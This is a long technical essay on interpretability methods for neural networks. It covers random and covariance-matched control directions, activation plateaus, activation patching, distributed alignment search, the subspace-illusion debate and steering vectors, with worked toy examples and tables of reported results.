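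An intervention could distinguish these explanations. For two edges at the current node, an experimenter would swap only the parts of their activations that match the eigenvector coordinates. If the transformer picks its next step by distance in those coordinates, it should now pick the other edge. Equally large swaps of other parts of the activations should not have this effect.

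## Control directions and the size of the perturbation

A large enough push in almost any direction changes what a network does. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, measured how often this happens in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model from Google. At each of three layers, they drew 50 random directions and scaled them to match the sparse autoencoder features they were studying. They added and subtracted each direction while the model answered 12 prompts, then used a language model to judge whether the outputs showed a consistent effect. Of the random directions, 72% passed at the earliest layer, 60% at the middle layer and 40% at the latest.

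The random directions' effects were mostly diffuse. Danilov and colleagues could not assign a clear type of effect to 69–85% of the random directions that passed, compared with 21–26% of the real features. Several real features made a role-playing model return to its assistant persona, but none of the random directions did. So a consistent effect is weak evidence by itself, and the comparison with random directions shows which effects are unusual.

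### Four controls

The simplest control is an *isotropic* random direction, chosen so that every direction is equally likely. Real activations vary little along most of these directions, so a *covariance-matched* control draws random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. These vectors lie mostly along directions in which activations naturally vary.

Isotropic and covariance-matched controls can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose an activation has 100 coordinates with a total variance of 100, half of it in coordinate h₁, and the output is h₁. A random perturbation with a mean squared length of 1 has a mean squared effect of 0.01 if it is isotropic and 0.5 if it is covariance-matched. A candidate direction of length 1 with an h₁ entry of 0.5 has a squared effect of 0.25, which is 25 times the effect of the isotropic control but half that of the covariance-matched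 one.

Matching the covariance still doesn't reproduce real activations. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, generated synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and passed them through the layers of three language models. Real activations generally grew longer from layer to layer, while synthetic ones often shrank. At the best layer of each model, a real activation grew more than a synthetic one 96.5–99.7% of the time.

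A stricter control uses the difference between two real activations. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) build their feature directions by averaging activation differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They build the control by averaging 30 differences between randomly paired prompts, so it lacks only the shared concept.

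The strictest control is a *wrong-target edit*, which uses the same procedure to change something other than the intended target. In a test of subject-verb agreement, it might change the number of a noun that is not the subject.

| Control | Explanation it rules out if the edit does more |
|---|---|
| Isotropic random direction | Any push of this size would do it |
| Covariance-matched random direction | Any push where activations vary a lot would do it |
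| Difference between real activations | Any change from one real input towards another would do it |
| Wrong-target edit | Any edit made by this procedure would do it |

Some experiments replace the whole activation instead of shifting it along a direction. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) does this at the second mention of a name in a prompt, using either the activation from a prompt with a different name in that position or a random vector of the same length. Both replacements remove the original activation, but only the first brings in another name, so comparing their results separates the effect of the new name from the effect of the disruption.

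One control direction is not enough, whatever its type. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the most sensitive direction they tested could be about 70 times as sensitive as the least, measured by KL divergence. Researchers should compare an edit's effect with the whole spread of control effects.

### What counts as the same size

Researchers usually match two perturbations by length, using h′ = h + εv with the same ε and a v of length 1 for each. This can change both the length and the direction of the activation h, but each transformer layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it. If h has length 20, adding 5 along h leaves the next layer's input the same, while adding 5 at right angles to h rotates that input by about 14°.

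The alternative is to keep the length of h constant and match the angle. If u is a unit vector perpendicular to h, rotating h towards u by an angle α gives

h(α) = cos α · h + sin α · ‖h‖ · u

The activation then moves a distance of 2‖h‖ sin(α/2).

*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026) compared rotating representations with purely scaling them, using perturbations that moved them the same distance. The perturbations were applied to Pythia-410M, a small language model, at every token and at each layer from 8 to 15. Unperturbed, the model had a prediction loss of 4.107 and an accuracy of 89.5% on 200 verb agreement tests.

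| Distance moved | Loss increase, scaling | Loss increase, rotation | Agreement accuracy, scaling | Agreement accuracy, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |

At a distance of 1, rotation raised the loss about 43 times as much as scaling did, but scaling reduced agreement more. Which perturbation has the larger effect therefore depends on what the researcher measures.

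The ranking also depends on the model. In TinyLlama-1.1B, small scalings raised the loss about five times as much as small rotations did. Vardhan and Teja suspect this is because TinyLlama uses a different kind of normalisation, RMSNorm. That difference can't fully explain the result, because both kinds of normalisation remove the overall scale. In Pythia, perturbations that all started at a distance of 5 had grown by the final layer to 124 for rotations and 39 for scalings.

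If the measured effect is movement along some direction, the control also has to account for the cosine between that direction and the perturbed one. Danilov and colleagues measured how far each feature moved later activations along an axis from assistant to role-played character. A feature that already points along this axis trivially moves activations along it. So they pushed activations along 40 randomly chosen sparse autoencoder directions, fitted a line predicting the movement from the cosine with the axis, and counted only each feature's movement beyond that prediction.

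None of these ways of matching perturbations accounts for how far activations naturally move along a direction, so a dormant direction is not a fair control even when the perturbations have equal length.

### The sensitive-directions episode in GPT-2

A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs an activation exactly. In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2's residual stream with such reconstructions on 2 million tokens. Depending on the layer, they produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as random points at the same distance from the original activation. The ratio stayed above 2 when he replaced the activation at a single token, so the effect was not just due to errors building up across the text. He called the errors pathological, and it seemed that sparse autoencoders systematically lost something important to the model's predictions.

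Gurnee recognised that using isotropic random points might be a problem. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) had proposed stricter baselines in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They pushed an activation towards either a covariance-matched random activation or another real one. The output changed sooner when they pushed towards real activations than towards random ones, which suggested that GPT-2 is especially sensitive to combinations of true features.

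Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in these baselines. The direction from h to a target x is x − h, which contains −h. Moving a fraction t of the way gives

h′ = h + t(x − h) = (1 − t)h + tx

Pushing an activation h toward another real activation also removes part of h. At layer 6 of GPT-2, two real activations are about 82 apart on average, so a push of length 41 typically halves the contribution of h. A push along a sparse autoencoder direction generally doesn't remove part of h in this way, so comparing the two pushes is unfair.

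The corrected baseline, called a *mixture*, perturbs the original activation h along x₁ − x₂, where neither vector is h. Mixtures changed the output less than the old baselines did for both real and synthetic activations, and the gap between the two almost disappeared. Most of the supposed sensitivity to real activations had come from subtracting h.

Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's comparison. The reconstructions still did much more damage than isotropic points, but generally about as much as mixture pushes of the same length. At layer 6, reconstructions and mixture pushes did nearly equal damage, regardless of the autoencoder's sparsity. At other layers, the reconstructions sometimes did more damage and sometimes less, according to Daniel Lee's online account of the experiments (2024).

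*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the reconstruction error vector and more than 90% of its norm, so there is little reason to expect these errors to resemble isotropic noise.

The new baseline also weakened a result in the autoencoders' favour. Their individual directions all had larger effects than isotropic ones, which earlier work had taken as a sign that the model uses those directions. Compared with mixtures, some had larger effects and some had smaller ones. Directions from sparser autoencoders had larger effects, and autoencoders trained specifically to preserve the model's output had no advantage. These results are averages over tokens, and Lee and Heimersheim warn that individual response curves looked less clear-cut.

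### Activation plateaus

For a linear network, a graph of the change in a late layer against the size of the perturbation is a straight line from the origin. For a real activation in a language model, the curve starts with an almost flat section, called an *activation plateau*, then rises sharply and eventually levels off.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) measures the width by counting the steps until the activation at layer 11 has moved by 20. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measure it as an angle. They rotate h, take the median response over 30 prompts, and record the angle at which this median reaches half of the largest response along the weaker of the two directions they are comparing.

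KL divergence is a poor measure for detecting a plateau. It is 0 when there is no perturbation and is never negative, so any smooth KL curve starts flat, even for a network whose logits are linear in h. The distance between late activations is a better measure because it grows in proportion to a small perturbation. If its slope starts low and then rises, that change comes from the network and not from the measure.

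Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the layers correct errors by drawing perturbed activations back into regions they call basins. They moved along circles through pairs of activations and measured how much the layers stretched each part. They usually found a barrier, a section where small differences grew quickly, between two real activations, and usually found none between two synthetic ones. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, pushing the activation at a single token into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

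The plateau seems to depend more on where a perturbation starts than on whether its direction comes from real data. Lee and Heimersheim found little difference between real and synthetic mixtures, which seems to conflict with Finlayson and colleagues' result. But Lee and Heimersheim always started from a real activation and varied only the direction of the perturbation, whereas Finlayson and colleagues varied the starting point.

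### What a plateau does to gradients

Gradients, like the Jacobian and Fisher formulas, describe only the effects of small perturbations. On a plateau, where the output barely changes, they miss the steep change a few degrees away. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) reports that these plateaus appear much larger than the regions of activation space where a network is exactly linear, so recomputing the gradient after a small step may not help either.

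Plateaus also complicate null results from probe attacks. A small attack may flip the probe's prediction but stay on the plateau, in which case the output hardly changes even if the network uses the feature. Before interpreting a null result, a researcher should increase the perturbation until a control direction changes the output.

Gradients can still help predict the effect of a push. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, found that the length of a random push correlated only weakly with the change in a model's loss. Pushes in different directions could differ in effect by up to three orders of magnitude. The gradient's prediction generally correlated better with the actual change, especially for small pushes and later layers. From layer 3 of GPT-2 onwards, the loss was also steeper along differences between real activations than along random directions,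 including covariance-matched ones.

The two sets of results are consistent if plateaus build up over many layers. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturb the network at layer 2 and measure the effect near the end because plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the perturbation from the measurement. If so, gradients should be least reliable for edits to early layers.

### Contrastive directions and feature-specific error correction

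If layers suppress noise but let features through, a push along a feature should leave the plateau at a smaller angle than other pushes. Early experiments in the project tested this in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. The candidate features were *contrastive directions*, each the difference between the mean activations of two matched sets of prompts: English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, or male and female. Pushes along these directions left the plateau at much smaller angles than pushes along random differences between real activations. Sparse autoencoder directions mostly behaved like the random differences.

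As the researchers rotated Qwen3's activations towards Mandarin, its output began to change at about the angle where the internal plateau ended. At around 20°, roughly 80% of the output tokens were Mandarin.

The advantage does not hold on every input. In the later paper's example using wealth and gender directions in Gemma, the feature's effect exceeded that of isotropic random directions on at least 63% of prompts at every angle.

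Early departure could simply mean that the network is sensitive to a direction, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim devised a more specific test. It relies on *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Each active feature then causes small false readings of the others. According to theory, a network can compute with such features only if it suppresses these false readings, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call *feature-specific error correction*. The network should then respond more strongly to a perturbation along one feature's direction than to one of equal length split between two.

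Let x and y be the parts of a push along two directions when the plateau ends, and let x₀ and y₀ be the sizes needed along each direction alone. They fit the exponent p in

(x/x₀)^p + (y/y₀)^p = 1

If p is 2 and the two directions are equally sensitive, only the total length of the push matters, so splitting it between them makes no difference. For higher p, an evenly split push has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a push along one direction to have the same effect. This factor approaches √2 as p grows, because each direction then has its own threshold. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, with the extra length calculated from the mean exponent. The MELBO method searches without labels for directions with large downstream effects.

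| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Extra length for an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

The effect is small, but contrastive directions had exponents above 2 in all six models tested, and the exponents fell steadily towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the candidate features. The same happened in a toy network whose true features they knew. Since the candidate directions are only approximate, the exponents for the true features may be higher.

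The result for sparse autoencoders is consistent with the earlier one, because dividing by x₀ and y₀ removes each direction's overall sensitivity. A direction can therefore be as insensitive as a random one and still have an exponent above 2.

A Jacobian or Fisher analysis could not have shown any of this, because both use a quadratic form, for which p is always 2. A quadratic form also has at most as many perpendicular eigenvectors as the space has dimensions, which is too few to identify every feature in superposition.

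A direction with an exponent above 2 is not necessarily a feature. The researchers searched for directions with high exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They also acknowledge that plateaus might arise without any correction specific to features. The network might be robust in general, or it might tend to return activations to a curved surface where real activations lie.

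### Random and wrong-target controls in a world model

Controls can also reveal that a test of success is too easy. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) is the study that found the four velocity directions in a network simulating two discs. To pass its test, the network's next 12 predictions after a single edit had to follow the path that a simulator computed for the new velocity. As controls, Liu and Chen ran the network with no edit, with a random push of the same length, with an edit meant for the other disc, and with an edit meant for another time.

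They settled the procedure on three networks and then tested it on three new ones. Two of the new networks passed both with and without collisions. The third passed with collisions but failed without them, where 71% of its predictions met all the requirements. The random push did not reach the target in any of the three, and the wrong-disc and wrong-time controls also gave the required results.

Liu and Chen then tried to change a disc's position by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20. The edit succeeded in all three development networks at every size when judged by the predicted path alone, but so did the random push and making no edit. The intended edit also failed the comparison with the wrong-disc edit in every network. The network may well use position, but this experiment gives no evidence that the edit changed it.

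## Swapping in values from other inputs

*Activation patching* swaps in a value that the network computed on another input. An attack or a push along an eigenvector instead constructs a new activation, which may be one that no real input would produce.

### Patching one activation

The sentence openings "The key near the cabinet" and "The keys near the cabinet" differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The first is the *base* and the second is the *source*. A researcher runs the network on the source and stores its activations, then runs it on the base, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the stored one. The remaining layers compute as usual.

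Let M be logit(are) − logit(is). The usual score is the fraction of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

recovered = (M_patched − M_base) / (M_source − M_base)

If M is −3 on the base, 3 on the source and 1.5 after the patch, the patch recovers 75% of the gap.

Repeating this at every layer and position shows how the information travels. At the input, the two runs differ only at "key" and "keys", so patching that position fully recovers the other run's prediction. Patching the final position after the last layer does the same, because the prediction depends only on that position. In the layers between, the effect moves from the first of these positions to the second.

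The patch copies everything that differs between the two runs at the patched location, so the two inputs should differ as little as possible. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, rebuilt six agreement tasks whose input pairs changed the noun as well as its number, such as "senators" and "minister". Changing only the noun had no effect on the output on average. But they acknowledge that even pairs that change only the number can't separate grammatical number from the plural form of the word.

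### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The *clean* run shows the behaviour and the *corrupted* run does not. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour when everything else stays corrupted. The reverse, copying a corrupted activation into the clean run, tests whether the clean activation is necessary for the behaviour.

The two tests can disagree. Suppose units A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

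| Network produces the behaviour if | Restoring A alone | Breaking A alone |
|---|---|---|
| A or B is 1 | restores it | changes nothing |
| A and B are both 1 | changes nothing | breaks it |

A restoring patch can therefore detect a redundant copy that a breaking patch or an ablation would miss, but it misses a unit that works only together with others. With singular and plural sentences, either can serve as the clean run, and a patch that restores "are" also breaks "is", so it makes sense to run every patch in both directions.

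### The gradient shortcut

A network with 32 layers and a 20-token sentence needs 640 patched runs for one pair. *Attribution patching* estimates all of them from one run on each input and one backward pass:

effect ≈ (h_source − h_base) · ∇M(h_base)

This is the same linear approximation as in the Jacobian methods, but the perturbation is the actual difference between the activations on two inputs. A dormant direction gets a score near zero because that difference has almost no component along it.

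The approximation can be very accurate near the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz took the gradient halfway between the two activations instead of at the base. At the final activation, their estimate of the average effect was off by a median of 0.05–3.8%, depending on the model. On test sets that contained each pair in both directions, taking the gradient at the base roughly doubled the error and reversed its sign. The approximation is riskier in early layers, because an activation on a plateau has a small gradient even if swapping it would change the answer. Researchers can use the approximation to choose candidates and then actually patch those.

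### A vision transformer that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with probing in a 12-layer vision transformer. The network cuts an image into squares and treats each as a token. It makes its prediction from an extra token, the *CLS token*, which gathers information from the others. Huang and Chang fine-tuned the network to count between 1 and 10 black shapes, which it eventually did without error.

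Their main example paired a clean image of two objects, A and B, with a corrupted image of only A. They patched in both directions and measured the logit difference between the answers "2" and "1". They also trained linear probes to predict the total count from single tokens.

| Token patched | Layers | Could a probe read the count? | Did patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where B was or would be | early | poorly | yes |
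| Object A, present in both images | middle | weakly | yes |
| Object A | final | over 90% accuracy | no |
| CLS | middle | over 90% accuracy | no |
| CLS | final | yes | yes |

In the second row, swapping one image's A for the other's in the middle layers changed the count from 1 to 2, or from 2 to 1. This is surprising because the swap should change nothing if the token represents only A. The token must therefore have picked up information about the rest of the image.

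Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's token from an image with three objects into an image with only the rectangle. The answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3, so the information the token carried was imprecise. They report the same general pattern across 20 pairs of images.

I think part of the mismatch arises because the probe has to identify one of ten counts, while the patch only has to change whether "1" or "2" is more likely. Rough information can therefore be enough for the patch to work but not for the probe.

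The two null results also differ in strength. The prediction comes from the CLS token after the last layer, so whatever the object tokens still hold at that point can't affect it. The null result for the middle-layer CLS token is less clear, because later layers keep writing to it from the unpatched object tokens and may overwrite the swapped count. Huang and Chang suggest something similar.

### Interchange interventions

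Patching can also test a hypothesis about which algorithm a network follows. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, x + y + z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y and stores the result at location L. To test this, we run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6), then copy the value at L from the source run into the base run. If the hypothesis is right, the output will be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. It would instead be 9 if L held only x, 15 if L held the whole sum, and 6 if the network didn't use L.

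They call such a patch an *interchange intervention*. *Interchange accuracy* is the share of base and source pairs for which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. A probe's accuracy can be high just because L contains the right information, but high interchange accuracy also requires the later layers to respond to that information correctly.

The paper applied the method to a difficult test of logical inference between sentences, on which a BERT model scored 88.5% and an older recurrent network scored 46.3%. BERT partly followed the tree-shaped algorithm that determines the test's labels, while the recurrent network showed no sign of following it.

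### Distributed alignment search

Copying whole units works only if the network keeps each variable in its own units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network where copying whole units fails. The network computes "p and q" from two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20°, so each unit mixes both inputs. The network answers "true" if the two units' values add up to more than 1.8.

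If the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1), swapping in the source's value of p should make the answer true. Their hidden activations are (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28) respectively, so copying the first unit from the source gives (0.60, 0.94). The sum is 1.54, and the answer stays false. But rotating both activations back by 20°, swapping the first coordinate and rotating the result forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), and the answer becomes true.

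*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns the rotation. For a single direction v of length 1, the patch is

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

Gradient descent adjusts v, or several perpendicular directions, to make the network's output match the algorithm's prediction as often as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher must choose the number of directions, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number too. Since h′ mixes activations from two inputs, it may be an activation that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies this possibility.

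DAS reached 100% interchange accuracy on a network trained to determine whether (w = x) = (y = z), with w = x and y = z as the intermediate variables. It also reached 100% on a language model that determined whether one sentence follows from another, with "the first word entails the second" as the variable. In the language model, however, the subspace DAS found broke down into separate representations of the two words. The perfect score therefore did not show that the model had computed the relation at that point, since it may only have stored the information needed to compute the relation later.

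### The subspace illusion

A learned direction can also pass the test by using a path that is normally inactive in the network. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, illustrates this with a network that has three hidden units, d, q and c. On an input z, their activations are (z, 0, z), and the output is c + 2q, which equals z. Only c carries z to the output, because d is *disconnected* (the output does not depend on it) and q is *dormant* (it is 0 on every input).

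We patch from z = −1 into z = 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The base activation (1, 0, 1) has coordinate 1/√2 along v, and the source activation (−1, 0, −1) has coordinate −1/√2. The patch therefore adds −√2·v = (−1, −1, 0) to the base activation.

| Direction patched | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| d alone | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| q alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| c alone | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
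| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |
| d and q together | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching along v flips the output just as patching along c does, although d never affects the output and q never varies. The variation in d determines how far the patch moves the activation, and part of that movement is along q, which flips the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 when it had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They used DAS to find two directions that encode which name came first, one in the hidden units of the feed-forward network in layer 8 and one in the residual stream just after it. In the table, 100% means the patch made the two names equally likely on average.

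| What the patch replaced | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All feed-forward units | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in those units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

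The feed-forward network maps 3,072 hidden units to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation have no effect on its output. Most of the learned direction's effect in the hidden activation depended on its component in those dimensions. For the residual stream, the researchers treated the dimensions that three important attention heads do not read as disconnected, and removing the learned direction's component in those dimensions made little difference.

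They expect such directions in nearly every feed-forward layer between a component that writes a feature to the residual stream and one that reads it. The layer's hidden units will usually reflect the feature, and some change to them will usually push the output the right way, so a direction that combines the two will seem to carry the feature. They found an even more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which supports this explanation.

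### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They argue that these directions reflect distributed representations, and that the test for an illusion would also reject good explanations. They apply the test to c in the three-unit network. The part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector keeps only 20% of the effect.

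This argument depends on the length of the vector. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is much shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 gives (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along that vector has the full effect. Wu and colleagues mention rescaling in a footnote and expect it to make matters worse for c, but it improves them. Even so, the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Removing the disconnected part of the illusory direction and rescaling gives exactly the same vector, so the test accepts both. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the layer's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

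Their objections to the experiments are stronger. They think a patch that flips 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% right, has failed to find any structure. They also point out that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage when the model's output barely changes. For example, if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%. That is true, but the average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% is substantial. Makelov and colleagues argue that three components with that effect would together change the answer.

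A second experiment is easier to fault. DAS learned directions that made GPT-2 XL replace one fact with another, such as giving "Rome" instead of "Paris" as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The researchers learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reply that this shows only that some direction can produce a given answer, which they consider unsurprising.

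The deeper disagreement is about which coordinates reflect how the network works. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output by −2, and patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 changes it by +2, so one could say that the network uses both directions and that their effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues concede that a rotation of the three-unit network makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one, so calling it an illusion there depends on the choice of coordinates. They argue that in GPT-2 the same rotation would have to mix feed-forward units with the residual stream, which do different jobs.

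The −8% result bears most directly on whether GPT-2 uses the direction. Replacing all the feed-forward units transfers every difference between the two inputs at that point, in any coordinate system, yet it doesn't push the answer towards the other name. So the layer's natural variation doesn't carry the order of the names to the output on these sentences. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own search, with an interchange accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward units. The two groups disagree about what to call the direction, but neither found evidence that GPT-2 relies on it.

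### When a part does more than the whole

Oddly, the GPT-2 table also shows that patching the direction has a larger effect than patching the entire activation that contains it, even in the residual stream, where the direction seems sound.

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this can happen. In the linear approximation, the effects of patching an activation's perpendicular parts separately add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together push the output in the opposite direction. In the three-unit network, the most effective direction is about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), halfway between the direction in which the activation varies and the direction the output responds to. Patching along it from z = −1 into z = 1 changes the output from 1 to about −3.2, although the network's actual output for z = −1 is −1.

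DAS tends to find such directions when its training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, as the usual one does. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 language models on up to 90 tasks each, patching the last activation before the output. Patching the whole activation at that point has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. Patching only the learned direction had a significantly larger effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. On the agreement pairs that changed only the subject's number, the median effect was 1.20 to 2.14 times that of the whole activation, depending on the model. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, the learned direction's effect was typically within about 3% of that target.

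In earlier layers of six small models, patching the learned direction changed the output more than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, patching the direction changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small; the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the input.

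They recommend reporting the effect of the whole activation next to that of any learned direction. This comparison would have flagged the feed-forward direction in GPT-2, whose effect was 46.7%, against −8% for the whole activation. It would not flag (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the three-unit network, whose effect equals that of the whole activation. It also flags the residual-stream direction's effect as inflated, which is a reason to distrust the size of the effect but not necessarily the direction.

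### Flexible maps can align almost anything

DAS looks for variables in straight directions, but a network might store them in some curved arrangement. The obvious extension is to replace the rotation with a more flexible invertible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on this map, almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

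- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Different inputs never produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to line up with the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, because every input has its own activation, the map can give each input a code with two parts, one for the algorithm's variable and one for everything else. An interchange intervention combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. If no real input has that combined code, the inverse map can send it to any unused activation that makes the network give the predicted answer. The map then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

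Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be found in practice. For the task with two names, they trained nonlinear maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The maps reached near-perfect interchange accuracy even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map fitted the model almost perfectly from the beginning. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model's performance improved.

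Some alignments failed. One algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first input and does the rest in one step, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps still being too simple. More importantly, the nonlinear maps for the name task failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences. The theorem establishes only that a map exists, not that a map learned from examples will work on new inputs.

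Probes have the same problem, because a flexible enough classifier can learn the task by itself. Searching only for a linear direction makes this much less likely, and Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps if there is reason to think the network stores the feature linearly. But linear maps can still mislead, because the subspace illusion needs only one direction. They also sometimes had a higher interchange accuracy than the network's accuracy on the task.

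In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect the result to an older worry in philosophy that, under a loose enough mapping, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. They suggest judging a mapping by how well it generalises and predicts. For grammatical number, one could learn the direction from some nouns and verbs, then test it unchanged on sentences with different words and structure.

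## Adding a feature: steering vectors and sparse autoencoder features

*Steering* adds the same vector to the activation on every input:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the *steering vector* and α is the strength. Researchers usually add v to the residual stream at one layer, often at every token position. A patch sets an activation to its value on another input, but in steering the researcher chooses how far to move it. This makes it easy to change the output but harder to tell whether the network normally uses the direction of v.

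### Where the vector comes from

The most common choice of v is a difference of means, v = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ is the average activation on texts with the property and μ₋ is the average on texts without it. Adding this v with α = 1 moves μ₋ exactly to μ₊. v can also be the weight vector of a linear probe or the top eigenvector from a Recursive Feature Machine.

*From Stories to Features* computed difference-of-means vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, using 2,000 matched stories per pair. Language models wrote the stories at a cost of about $0.48 per pair. The paper scaled each vector to the typical length of an activation at its layer, so α = 0.5 adds a vector half that long. It then asked Llama-3.1-8B, steered at this strength, for a post about whether people can change their socioeconomic circumstances. Steered towards "hardiness", the model wrote that determination and hard work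 could free anyone. Steered towards "helplessness", it wrote that people born into poverty rarely rise above it. A language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance and fluency. At the best layer and strength, the average combined score ranged from 1.18 to 1.27 across the three models tested.

A sparse autoencoder supplies directions without labels. It writes an activation as

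h = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ + error

where b is a constant vector, the dᵢ are learned directions, and the coefficients fᵢ are never negative and mostly zero. A feature is active when its coefficient is above zero. To steer with feature i, researchers add a multiple of dᵢ.

### Strong pushes replace the computation

Successful steering shows that a direction can produce a behaviour but, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the added vector may bypass the earlier computation that would normally create the feature. In the earlier toy network, for example, adding to the dormant unit h₅ reliably produces plural verbs.

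As the steering strength α grows, the prompt's effect on the output disappears. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove this for transformers steered at every position in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. Each later layer rescales its input, so what it adds to the residual stream stays bounded while αv keeps growing. The final activation therefore approaches the direction of v, whatever the prompt, and the logits approach those that v alone would give. When they steered towards joy with α = 200, the most probable next tokens included "happiness", "joyful" and "laughter". At this strength, the experiment shows which words v promotes, but not how the network processes a prompt.

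### Dose-response curves

A dose-response curve shows the output at many values of α. Its shape can be surprising even in a very simple model. Suppose steering adds α·m to a token's logit, where m differs between tokens. The token's probability is then proportional to its original probability times exp(αm), and

d(log probability)/dα = m − (average m under the current probabilities)

As α grows, tokens with high m gain probability, so the average m rises. A token with an intermediate m becomes more likely until the average exceeds its m, and then becomes less likely. The table shows this for three words with m equal to 0, 1 and 2.

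| Strength α | "fine" (m = 0) | "happy" (m = 1) | "ecstatic" (m = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 2.25 | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| 5 | 0% | 6% | 94% |

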